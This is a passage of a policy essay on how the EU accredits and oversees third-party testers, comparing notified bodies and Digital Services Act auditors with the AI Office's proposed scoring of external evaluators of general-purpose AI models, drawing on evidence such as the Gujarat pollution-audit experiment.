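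The final amendments largely fix this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires both checks for AI in these products and continued monitoring of the company's procedures. It also moves machinery out of this group, so the AI requirements for machines will come from separate rules under machinery law.

#### Independence and competence

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, that company's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Notified bodies routinely work for rival manufacturers, so this can't limit them to one client each. The client can still pay for the assessment.

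The ban on consultancy is stricter. A notified body can't give advice that might conflict with its independence, and its senior managers and assessors can't help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems. A similar rule for general-purpose models would affect evaluators that help a developer fix its safeguards and later test the fixes. Developers would lose some useful advice, but evaluators would no longer be assessing their own work.

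Notified bodies must always have enough staff who understand the relevant AI technology, the data and the legal requirements. They also need liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or does the assessment itself. The Code of Practice doesn't require the evaluators that developers hire to have insurance. A large claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit evaluator, but insurance might be expensive because insurers have little experience pricing this risk.

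#### Subcontracting

A notified body can pass specific tasks to a subcontractor or subsidiary if the client agrees, but it remains fully responsible for the work. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 33 AI Act Subsidiaries of notified bodies and subcontracting* shows that the subcontractor must meet the same requirements as the notified body, which must tell its notifying authority about the arrangement. According to activeMind.legal, the notified body must keep records of the subcontractor's qualifications and work for five years after the arrangement ends. It also needs enough expertise of its own to judge that work.

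Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, reports in *Notified bodies* that European accreditors recently added a chapter on subcontracting to their shared rules for accrediting notified bodies.

#### Losing the designation

If a notified body stops meeting the requirements, its notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The authority must also identify any certificates the body should not have issued and have them suspended or withdrawn. The Commission can also investigate a body and remove it if the member state fails to act. These powers haven't prevented some serious failures by notified bodies for other products, but they make someone responsible for reviewing past results. Nobody has that responsibility when an evaluator of general-purpose models turns out to be incompetent.

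#### How many there are

No reliable count of bodies notified under the AI Act was available in early December 2026, though anyone can look up individual bodies in NANDO, the Commission's public database. The number is probably small. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI. Germany's law implementing the Act only cleared the upper house of parliament in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG* (2026), a press release from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies.

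A low number of bodies designated under the AI Act matters less for products such as medical devices, which already have their own notified bodies. Those bodies can assess the AI in these products without a new designation if authorities have already checked their independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Biometric systems have no such transitional arrangement, so their makers will need newly designated bodies if the official standards are still missing when the rules for these systems start on 2 December 2027.

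### AI systems but not models

The Act's rules on notified bodies are in its chapter on high-risk AI systems, and the separate chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI a notified body can assess, and one of them covers generative AI systems, "including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". A body with this code that was also designated for medical devices could assess a medical chatbot built on a leading model, but its designation wouldn't cover the model itself.

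The body might still examine the model, because Annex VII of the Act lets it ask for access to a system's trained model, including the relevant parameters, if every other reasonable way of checking the system has failed. But it would check whether the chatbot was accurate and reliable enough for its medical purpose, and would have no reason to investigate whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

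The Omnibus also amended Article 75 to give notified bodies a new role. The AI Office now supervises many AI systems whose developer, or another company in its group, also made the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the Office is responsible for that assessment before the system goes on sale.

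Article 75 requires the Commission to use notified bodies for this work. The Commission "shall entrust" the tests or assessments to them, "in which case" they act on its behalf. The words "in which case" look like a leftover from a version that made this optional. The Commission can take the work away immediately if a notified body does it badly.

Suppose a developer uses its own model to build a tool that detects callers' emotions from their voices. It can't fully apply official standards because they aren't ready. Normally, a company in this position could choose any suitable notified body. Here the developer has to apply to the Commission, which passes the work to a notified body that the developer pays directly. Article 75 doesn't say who picks the body, but presumably the Commission does, rather than the developer. Small companies should pay less, because the Act, in Osborne Clarke's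 marked-up copy, requires lower assessment fees for them.

Few systems are likely to take this route, since most that need a third-party assessment are either biometric or part of a regulated product, and the Office supervises few of the product-related ones. But it shows that EU law can let one party choose a tester and another pay. It also has the odd result that the emotion detector needs an outside certificate before release, while the far more capable model it is built on doesn't.

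The AI Office also has stronger powers to investigate these systems than to investigate models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, none of which Article 92 allows when they test a model. The Office can also appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help supervise these systems, and the Omnibus doesn't require them to be accredited.

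### Yearly audits without accreditation

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires audits but does not require the auditors to be accredited. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company is meeting its legal duties, including assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society.

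Article 37 of that law sets the criteria for auditors. They need proven expertise in risk management and relevant technical skills, and must follow professional standards. They must not:

- have provided other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, or provide them in the 12 months after the audit
- audit the same company for more than 10 years in a row
- accept a fee that depends on the result.

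No accreditation body checks any of this in advance. The platform picks an auditor that it believes meets the criteria, and the Commission can object later. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain in writing how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The platform must also publish the audit report, but can remove confidential information.

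The two laws can apply to the same product. If AI is built into a very large platform, the Omnibus treats the platform's own risk assessment and yearly audit as the first place to look for problems, but the AI Office can still investigate separately.

The Digital Services Act resembles the Code of Practice more than the notified-body system does, since under both the company chooses and pays an outsider that nobody has approved. But the Act's limits on the auditor's ties to the company are more precise than the Code's ban on financial dependence, which the Code doesn't define. The AI Office wouldn't need to build an accreditation system before recommending a 12-month gap between advising a developer and testing its model. Such limits can't guarantee that the tester is competent, and that assurance is the main thing accreditation adds.

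### Could the system work for model evaluation?

An accreditor has to know how a test should be done before it can confirm that a testing body does it properly. This is easier when test methods are stable. A laboratory can test toys for lead in much the same way for years, but evaluators of AI models often have to replace a test within months because the latest models get almost every question right or because the questions have leaked into training data.

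A laboratory can be accredited even if its tests change often, because ISO/IEC 17025 lets it use methods it has developed itself if it can show that they work. But several years can pass between full reassessments, and an evaluator may replace all its tests in that time. Official standards for high-risk AI systems are late, even though lawmakers have already defined what those systems must do. There is no similar agreement on what a good test for loss of control would look like. In model evaluation, agreement covers only some basic practices, such as keeping records and reporting uncertainty.

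Accreditation also relies on repeatable results. An AI model may give a different answer each time, but evaluators can account for this by repeating the test and reporting a margin of error. Differences between evaluators are harder to account for. Two competent teams may get very different scores from the same model if they use different tools or scoring methods. The developer may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time a second team tries to repeat a test.

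Laboratories in other fields find such problems by measuring identical samples and comparing their results. The international testing exercises that the AI Office joined are an early version of this for AI, though nobody used them to pass or fail the participants. An accreditor could go further by giving several evaluators a model that its developer had secretly trained to have an unusual but harmless ability, and seeing which of them found it. Regulation 765/2008 allows the EU to fund proficiency tests and laboratory comparisons that support its laws, so EU money might be available for such a test.

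An accreditation system needs enough testers and enough people to assess them. Experienced evaluators are scarce, and most people who could judge their work are employed by evaluators, developers or governments. An accreditor would have to train its own experts or borrow them from one evaluator to assess a competitor. Some leading evaluators, such as the American organisation METR, are also outside the EU, and a notified body must normally be established in a member state. Article 39 of the AI Act makes an exception for bodies from countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU.

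The accreditors themselves want AI to have a bigger place in the system. In European Accreditation's *EA position on the revision of Regulation 765* (2025), they asked the Commission to consider AI explicitly when it revises the Regulation, while leaving its foundations alone. The Commission had planned to propose changes to its wider framework for product rules by the end of September 2026, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. (KAN is a German body that works on safety standards.)

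An evaluator in the EU may be able to get accredited without new legislation. Regulation 765/2008 also covers voluntary accreditation, so the evaluator could ask its national accreditation body to assess it as a testing laboratory, if that body offers accreditation for this kind of work. The certificate would give it no special status under the AI Act, but could show a client that the evaluator is impartial, keeps proper records and doesn't exaggerate its findings. However, accreditors don't yet have a good way to test whether an evaluator can find a dangerous ability that a model doesn't readily show.

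## The AI Office's proposed scoring of evaluators

The AI Office wants a system for scoring the qualifications and independence of the external evaluators that developers hire under the Code of Practice. This is the closest thing to accreditation that the EU is currently proposing for these evaluators, but a score would have much less legal force than an accreditation certificate.

### The July workshop

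The Office took applications from 12 to 21 June 2026. The European Commission wanted people who had done good evaluations of systemic risks or written prominent papers about how to govern them. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them joined the online workshop on 15 July.

The Office presented its proposal at the workshop. According to the European Commission's summary, evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the skills to run evaluations, and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The participants mostly liked the proposal, but some had concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office replied during the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October. The summary doesn't describe the concerns or give a scale, weights or pass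 mark.

It isn't surprising that independence needed clarifying, since the Code leaves financial dependence undefined.

The Office aims to communicate "(parts of)" the system, which could mean publishing the criteria and leaving developers to apply them, telling each evaluator its score in private, or publishing a list of scores. Only a public list would help a customer judge whether the organisation that tested a model is any good.

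### Why one score per evaluator won't work

Under the Code, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular systemic risk it tests for. A team of excellent hackers that knows nothing about virology should score high on cyber offence and low on biological weapons.

An evaluator's independence depends on which developer it is working for. Suppose it gets 70% of its income from developer A and nothing from developer B. It could lose most of its budget by upsetting A, but has no such reason to be lenient with B. An evaluator that covers the four risks every signatory must assess and works for five developers would need four marks for expertise, one for each risk, and five for independence, one for each developer.

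The Office also has to decide whether a high mark for either expertise or independence can make up for a low mark for the other. A hypothetical evaluator with 9 out of 10 for expertise and 3 for independence would have the same total as one with 6 for both, but the first may be too close to its client to report bad news. The Code requires evaluators to be both adequately qualified and independent, so a minimum mark for each would fit its wording better than a total.

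Expertise is probably the easier of the two to judge. The Office could use the Code's examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams, such as three years' work in a relevant field. It could also read some of an evaluator's past reports and check them against the guidance that UK AISI published in July 2026. Besides the basic practices, the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and keep improving the prompts and tools until they bring out the model's full capabilities. An evaluator that gave a model one attempt at each task with no tools should lose marks, even if many of its staff have PhDs.

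### Measuring independence

Evaluators have themselves tried to define independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its minimum conditions for independence are that AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and that the organisation's pay shouldn't depend on its findings.

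These conditions are easy to check if the evaluator shows its contracts and accounts. But they leave out many possible conflicts of interest, as do the more detailed rules in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1 for not covering recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose if a competitor of the tested company owns part of it, but doesn't expressly stop the competitor from controlling the evaluator. An evaluator's donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

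Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented family. A man leaves the AI company he runs with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation. His father has invested in the company, and the father's charity pays for the evaluations. While he is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

The AI Office could deal with some of these ties by asking each evaluator about jobs, consulting, relatives and job offers, and by requiring major donors to declare their investments. The wording needs to cover donors explicitly, because a test for the developer's own influence could easily miss a donor who owns shares in the developer. Ties to family and friends are harder to define, since the Office would have to decide how close a friend must be to count.

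**Future access** is the hardest case. An evaluator may soften a report because it wants the developer to invite it back. As long as developers choose their evaluators, nearly all evaluators have this incentive, so it doesn't help the Office tell good evaluators from bad ones. Taking a few marks off every evaluator would change nothing. A developer's commitment to several years of access, whatever the evaluator finds, would do more to reduce the incentive.

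Independence scores would also need frequent updates, because an evaluator could get full marks in March and sign a large contract with the developer in April.

### The Network of Evaluators

The AI Office already has a Network of Evaluators, made up of people and organisations that took part in a workshop on 13 December 2024 or 28 April 2025 and agreed to join. Members applying to attend the July 2026 workshop only had to mention their membership and show that they focused on its topic. The European Commission mentions no test of members' work in its call, though membership could easily be mistaken for a mark of approval.

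The network includes research institutions, businesses and public bodies. More than 70 organisations attended the first workshop, according to the Danish version of the European Commission's announcement of the second, *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*. In a July 2025 talk, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, Sioli described the network as a way to advance the science of evaluation.

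The second workshop came closer to grading. Organisations that wanted to attend submitted recent evaluations, some through OpenReview, a website that academics use for peer review. Independent reviewers then rated these evaluations against quality criteria, and participants discussed the criteria in Brussels. The reviewers judged individual submissions, so an evaluator could have done well with one and badly with another.

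Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the Commission planned to use the reviews when writing detailed rules on evaluations. The Commission told EU lawmakers that it had no more workshops planned. Bertuzzi noted that peer review could add to AI companies' worries about confidentiality, since the reviewers may work for other evaluators or competitors. A scoring system that relies on peer review would face the same problem.

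### What a score would do in law

The scores could be purely advisory. A developer choosing an evaluator to test its model for cyber offence could compare the candidates' scores or assess the candidates itself using the Office's criteria. This would be most useful to a small developer that has never hired an evaluator. The Code lets small and medium-sized signatories ask the Office for help with external evaluation, and the Office would find it hard to recommend an evaluator it had given a low score.

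Scores could also affect how the Office checks compliance. A developer has to explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report it sends to the Office. If the developer chose a low-scoring evaluator, the Office could ask why, and might give its findings less weight.

The Code gives the Office some support for this. In the recitals of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the rule on external evaluators, signatories accept that they must read the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. If the Office issued its criteria as formal guidance, a signatory would struggle to argue that "adequately qualified" meant something looser. A workshop report that presents the Office's current views as subject to change is a weaker basis for holding signatories to the criteria.

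Even formal guidance couldn't add a duty to the Act, so the Commission couldn't fine a developer just for hiring a low-scoring evaluator. It could fine the developer only for breaching the Act itself, for example by testing too poorly to meet the duty to evaluate the model. Developers that haven't signed the Code could ignore the scores, although a high-scoring evaluator might still help them if the Office questioned their tests.

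A score could still work like a licence in practice. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have models with systemic risk. Evaluators therefore have very few possible clients, all of which the Office supervises. If each developer avoids low-scoring evaluators to prevent a dispute with the Office, a low score could put an evaluator out of this business.

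When the EU wants to require a licence, it does so by law. For instance, companies that issue bonds under the EU's green bond standard hire external reviewers to check the bonds, and these reviewers must register first. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2180* (2025) sets conditions for registration and covers the reviewers' management, the knowledge and training of their staff, and outsourcing. The AI Act has no such registration requirement for the evaluators that developers hire, so the AI Office can't forbid anyone to do the work.

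### How a score differs from accreditation

The table compares the proposed score with the accreditation that testing bodies for other products can get. The right-hand column includes some guesses, because the Commission's summary doesn't cover procedure.

| | Accreditation | AI Office score |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The testing body | Perhaps nobody, since the Office could score any evaluator that appears in a Model Report |
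| Who decides | A national accreditation body, which its foreign counterparts check | Presumably the AI Office, though developers could apply the criteria themselves |
| Appeal | Each member state must have an appeal procedure | Probably a complaint to the Office, or a difficult court case |
| Renewal | Regular monitoring, with a full reassessment every few years | Could change whenever the Office sees new work or changes its criteria |
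| Withdrawal | The accreditation body can suspend or withdraw the certificate | The Office could lower the score, but the evaluator could carry on working |

The biggest weakness is that evaluators have no clear way to appeal a score. To have an EU decision annulled, a company generally has to show that the decision has legal effects, and the Commission could argue that a non-binding score has none. An evaluator based in the EU could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration but can't overturn a decision. If the Office wants to publish scores, it should at least show each evaluator its marks beforehand, give reasons and correct factual mistakes.

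One advantage of a score over accreditation is that the Office can change it quickly. If an evaluator missed a dangerous ability that other testers found a month later, the Office could immediately lower the evaluator's score for that risk.

### Grading embedded evaluators

The Office's next workshop, in January 2027, is about embedded evaluators. In its call, the European Commission asks which qualifications they need beyond those discussed in July, and what role, if any, public tiers could play. A tier is a broad grade, so one evaluator might be in the top tier for embedded work and another in the second.

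Embedded evaluators do seem to need extra skills. Someone who is very good at making a model misbehave may be bad at interviewing its developers or noticing that a document is missing. Embedded evaluators also spend months with the developer's staff and may become too friendly with them. The call raises the possibility of moving individual evaluators to other work after a while, and of cooling-off periods, during which someone who has just left one side can't work for the other. A grade for the organisation wouldn't capture this risk, because it depends on the individual evaluator.

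The Commission suggests that a regulator such as the AI Office could grade evaluators. Much of the best evaluation work is confidential, and the call includes the question of how graders could take it into account. The AI Office would have a big advantage over other graders here because it already receives developers' full Model Reports, which should contain any available reports from external evaluators. It could compare an evaluator's findings with what happened after release without requiring anyone to publish confidential information.

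This evidence would be incomplete, because a restrictive contract can keep an evaluator's report out of the Model Report, and the developer may not have to send the Office work on models it never released in the EU. The Office would also need to check that it could lawfully use one developer's confidential information to grade an evaluator for everyone else.

The Office isn't an entirely neutral grader either. FAR.AI and its partners are building tests for it under contract, and the Office would have an interest in giving its contractors good grades. An evaluator embedded at a developer might also worry that criticising the Office's supervision would lower its next score. The conflict is manageable if staff who don't handle those contracts do the grading, but the Office's safety unit is small, so separating the roles may be difficult.

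Other possible graders have worse problems than the Office does. Evaluators understand the work, but they would be judging their competitors. Developers know how embedded evaluators behaved, but they could punish the ones who caused them trouble. The Office should therefore treat developers' accounts of an evaluator as evidence and not let developers set the grade.

The Office particularly wants workshop proposals from people who have done embedded evaluations or plan to do so soon. It gives the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and a set of principles from Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, as examples of what a proposal could cover. This approach is reasonable when so few people have done such evaluations, but those with the most experience also have the most to gain from the rules, and the Office should expect evaluators to favour criteria they already meet.

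### Proposals for full accreditation

In March 2025, Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to go further, with a clear accreditation scheme for the Network of Evaluators under the Office's active oversight. The scheme would check competence, independence and "organizational integrity". They hoped developers would share sensitive information more readily with an evaluator that the Office had vetted. Accreditation would also have made membership of the Network, a loose group of workshop participants, a sign that an evaluator had met these criteria.

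In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that the evaluation community set up an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements for particular specialities. A biosecurity laboratory could then qualify to test for biological risks without also proving that it can inspect a company's computer security.

Another proposal is for policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body would be a non-profit organisation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would be free to change its methods as fast as the industry changes.

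This second body matters because a programme run by evaluators could go easy on its members. Several of the proposal's writers work for organisations that would probably want accreditation, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This conflict of interest doesn't make them wrong, and they have asked for a body that could punish them. But it is a good reason to set up the auditor of auditors before the evaluators have settled the standards among themselves.

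Brundage and colleagues also propose a separate four-level grade for each audit. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, it can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

The AI Office should consider grading each evaluation as well as scoring the evaluator. Suppose a highly rated evaluator gets three days with a model and can only use the public version. Its report may be worth less than one from an average team that had six weeks and a version without safeguards. The evaluator's score would still favour the first report, so a reader who wants to know whether the model is safe also needs a grade for the evaluation.

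Neither proposal has become law in the EU. The Office could adopt parts of them, such as separate grades for each speciality, without legislation. But creating a body to audit the auditors, with power over who may test models, would require a new law.

### Would scores make a shortage worse?

Under both proposals, the supply of evaluators has to grow. Soder and Oueslati want the AI Office and member states to support new evaluators with competitions and grants. Demand may also come from elsewhere, as News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

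The Code might require 120 outside tests a year, on the rough assumption that ten developers each release three models a year that need testing for all four of the listed risks. At 20 working days each, the tests would take 2,400 days of a team's time, or about 11 teams working all year. That number is possible, but the teams have different specialities, and several developers may want the same team in the same month. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter, its lead drafters also warned that hundreds of models could cross the Act's computing-power threshold within a few years.

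A strict pass mark could backfire because the Code exempts a developer from outside testing if it tries to appoint a qualified evaluator and fails. If only two evaluators pass for harmful manipulation and both are busy, a developer could claim this exemption and release its model with no outside test for that risk, when a mediocre test might have been better than none.

A public list of good evaluators could also make the exemption harder to abuse. If the list named eight suitable organisations, the Office could ask the developer whether it had contacted all of them and why each had said no. Whether scoring leads to more or less outside testing will therefore depend heavily on where the Office sets the pass mark.

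Another problem is that newcomers need a good score to get the experience that would earn them one. The Code's list of suitable qualifications already partly allows for this. In a field too new for anyone to have three years of experience, relevant study or work in a neighbouring field can count. The Office could also score the members of a new team on their earlier work. A lower tier would let a new evaluator take on limited work, or subcontract to a stronger one, while it builds a record.

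The criteria will also become outdated, some sooner than others. The Code lists designing a widely used test as an example of a suitable qualification, but the designer could keep that reputation for years after the test stops being useful. Good testing practices, such as giving the model proper tools and reporting uncertainty, should stay relevant for longer.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. The Office could do the same with scores, so that a score for cyber offence, for example, would lapse after a year, or earlier if the evaluator's main specialists left. This would mean more work for the Office, but an old score could be worse than none if developers relied on it to choose an evaluator that no longer had the right people.

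## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor

An evaluator with a top score from the AI Office would still have a reason to be lenient with a developer that could hire someone else next time. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and then checked the auditors' reports against independent measurements.

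### When honesty pays

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model is much better at hacking than its developer expected. The evaluator can say so plainly, or it can soften the finding by calling the results preliminary and spending most of the report on the hacking tasks the model failed.

The developer is a regular client whose contract earns the evaluator €300,000 a year after costs and could run for three more years. The evaluator will keep the contract if it softens its report, but has a 50% chance of losing it if it reports plainly. Reporting plainly would therefore cost it €450,000 on average, half of the €900,000 it could earn over the three years.

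Softening the report could also cost the evaluator money. If there is a 5% chance that someone exposes it, and exposure would cost €3 million in lost clients and legal claims, the expected cost is €150,000. An evaluator that cared only about money would still soften the report, because it would expect to end up €300,000 better off.

An evaluator is better off financially being honest when the chance of exposure for dishonesty, multiplied by the cost of exposure, is greater than the income it expects to lose by telling the truth. In this example, that chance would have to be above 15% (€450,000 divided by €3 million). The table shows results for different figures. All the figures, including those in this example, are invented.

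| Situation | Expected loss from honesty | Chance of exposure | Cost of exposure | Expected loss from softening | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €450,000 | 5% | €3 million | €150,000 | Softening |
| Another team often re-checks the work | €450,000 | 20% | €3 million | €600,000 | Honesty |
| Same re-checks, but the contract is worth twice as much | €900,000 | 20% | €3 million | €600,000 | Softening |
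| Someone else picks and pays the evaluator | €0 | 5% | €3 million | €150,000 | Honesty |
| The evaluator has many other clients to lose | €450,000 | 5% | €12 million | €600,000 | Honesty |
| The evaluator is small and has little to lose | €450,000 | 20% | €1 million | €200,000 | Softening |

Raising the chance of exposure to 20% takes more than re-checking one report in five, because the second team may also miss the problem. If it finds the problem half the time, re-checking a fifth of reports adds only about 10 percentage points to that chance.

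An AI evaluator who favors the developer probably has a low chance of being caught. The evaluator can make a model look less capable by giving it ten attempts at a task instead of a hundred, and it would be very hard to prove that the reason wasn't a lack of time. By the time someone discovers what the model can do, the developer may have replaced it.

Research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, which the Indian study cites, suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they want to. This could affect even the many AI evaluators who took the job because they worry about the dangers and would not bury a serious finding for money. Penalties may do little about a bias that evaluators don't notice, so it is probably better to remove their dependence on the company than to threaten them.

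### How a client can influence the result

The choice of evaluator may matter most, since it can distort results without anyone being dishonest. Suppose three honest teams use different tools, and for similar models one usually reports a hacking success rate of about 20%, another 35% and another 50%. A developer that knows this can get a low score by hiring the first team, without interfering in its work.

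The fee affects an audit even when it doesn't depend on the findings, though a fee that does is worse. If the fee pays for only a week of work, the evaluator has to stop early, and a model that would have completed a dangerous task on the fiftieth attempt looks safe.

The developer also negotiates the scope of the evaluation. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement. Customers could make this mistake even if every sentence in the report were true. The Code of Practice limits how far a developer can narrow the scope by requiring a test for each systemic risk, but a developer could still steer a test of cyber offence towards short, simple attacks.

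The hope of repeat work, which is the pressure in the calculation above, also affects evaluators that charge nothing, because they still need access to the developer's next model. AI evaluators generally rely on a mix of donations and company payments, according to Brundage and colleagues. Donations make it easier to survive losing a client, but they can't replace access to the developer's models.

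A remedy for one of these influences can leave the others in place. Paying evaluators from a common fund doesn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient team, and choosing the team at random doesn't help much if the developer can then cut the test to two days.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many of them hire and pay a private firm to conduct it. The written safeguards were stricter than any the EU has for AI evaluators. The state's pollution regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors that filed inaccurate reports.

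Letting factories choose and pay their own auditors didn't work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), auditors and factories said that a factory could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Taking the required measurements cost much more, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them.

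The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old rules paid an average of about 24,000.
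- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Of the audits at these factories, 29% had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which presumably attracted less attention than a suspiciously good result. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit when 59% were, according to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the research.

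Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories' average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made the biggest cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports for factories assigned to it with its reports for factories that had hired it, and the improvement held up. The same firms were more truthful when their client could no longer choose or pay them, so the experiment didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

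The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, which is plausible but untested. Without re-checks, a factory could secretly pay the auditor extra. Without random assignment, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of a proper audit.

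In 2012 the regulator approved the study's new rules (random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors) as permanent policy, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also reports that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

Before the experiment, Gujarat already certified auditors, limited repeat audits and threatened to withdraw certificates, yet 29% of audits were still false. An accreditation scheme for AI evaluators could fail in the same way if developers kept choosing and paying them. But the 29% figure doesn't apply to AI evaluators. Leading ones publish some of their work under their own names, and outsiders can test many models after release, so an evaluator that says something plainly false risks public exposure in a way that an obscure pollution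 auditor doesn't.

The remedy may also work less well for AI. A large gap between two laboratories' readings of the same chimney is suspicious if they measured it in the same way, but two AI evaluators may disagree for good reasons. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, and more of them volunteered for the new scheme than the researchers needed.

Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's reviews of them were mostly a formality. If the AI Office came to expect softened reports, it might stop reading them closely, and even honest evaluators would lose their influence. Public trust in AI audits is a separate question, since a survey could find that people believe the audits even if they are unreliable.

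### Credit ratings, breast implants and online platforms

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011. In one, Griffin and Tang examined a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans or bonds. The staff who monitored these products after the initial rating judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

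In the other study, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the calculation above, in which a bigger contract makes it more profitable to soften a judgment. Neither study assigned agencies at random, so other differences between the teams or agencies could explain part of the gap.

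Credit ratings resemble AI evaluations more closely than pollution readings do. A rating is an opinion about something that hasn't happened yet, and experts can honestly disagree about it, so an agency that slightly inflates a rating is hard to catch. AI evaluators are in much the same position and have even fewer potential clients.

An approved auditor failed to catch the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filling many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Women in dozens of countries received these implants. PIP paid the auditor, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the company's quality system. In a 2017 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

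The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to do these things, though they had to act on signs that a product might break the rules. EU law has since introduced unannounced visits for such products. TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it. If so, the problem was mainly that the auditor examined too little, and having someone else pay it wouldn't necessarily have helped. But an auditor that depends on its clients has little reason to visit them unannounced and search thoroughly.

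PIP could show its auditor one thing and sell another. AI evaluators face a similar problem because they have trouble confirming which version of a model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues report that model providers sometimes switch to a weaker version when their systems are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. This may be innocent, but a developer could also do it to cheat.

Online platforms also choose and pay the auditors who check them each year under the Digital Services Act. In the first reports, published in late 2024, several auditors reported that their clients had broken particular duties, so being paid by a client doesn't always stop an auditor from reporting violations. Repeat measurements were needed to show the extent of the problem in Gujarat, but nobody repeated a random sample of the platform audits, so we can't tell from the reported violations how many others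 the auditors missed or toned down.

### The case for letting companies choose

Financial auditing is the best argument that an audit can be useful even when the client pays for it. Companies have paid their own financial auditors for generations, and investors still rely on the results. A company needs lenders and shareholders to believe its accounts, so it has a reason to hire an auditor with a good reputation, and the auditor has a reason to protect that reputation.

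Reputation works best as a check on auditors when readers eventually learn whether a report was right. If a company collapses a month after a clean audit, people ask who audited it. But if an evaluator understates a model's hacking ability, the error may never come to light, because criminals rarely disclose which model they used.

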